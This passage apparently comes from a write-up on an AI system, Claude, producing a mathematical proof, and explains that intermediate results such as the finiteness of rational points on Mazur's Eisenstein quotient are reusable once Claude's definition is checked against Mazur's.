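The intermediate theorems that Claude needed for the proof are more reusable. One example is the theorem that Mazur's Eisenstein quotient has only finitely many rational points. This theorem is about abelian varieties that do exist, so other mathematicians could cite it after checking that Claude's definition of the quotient agrees with Mazur's.
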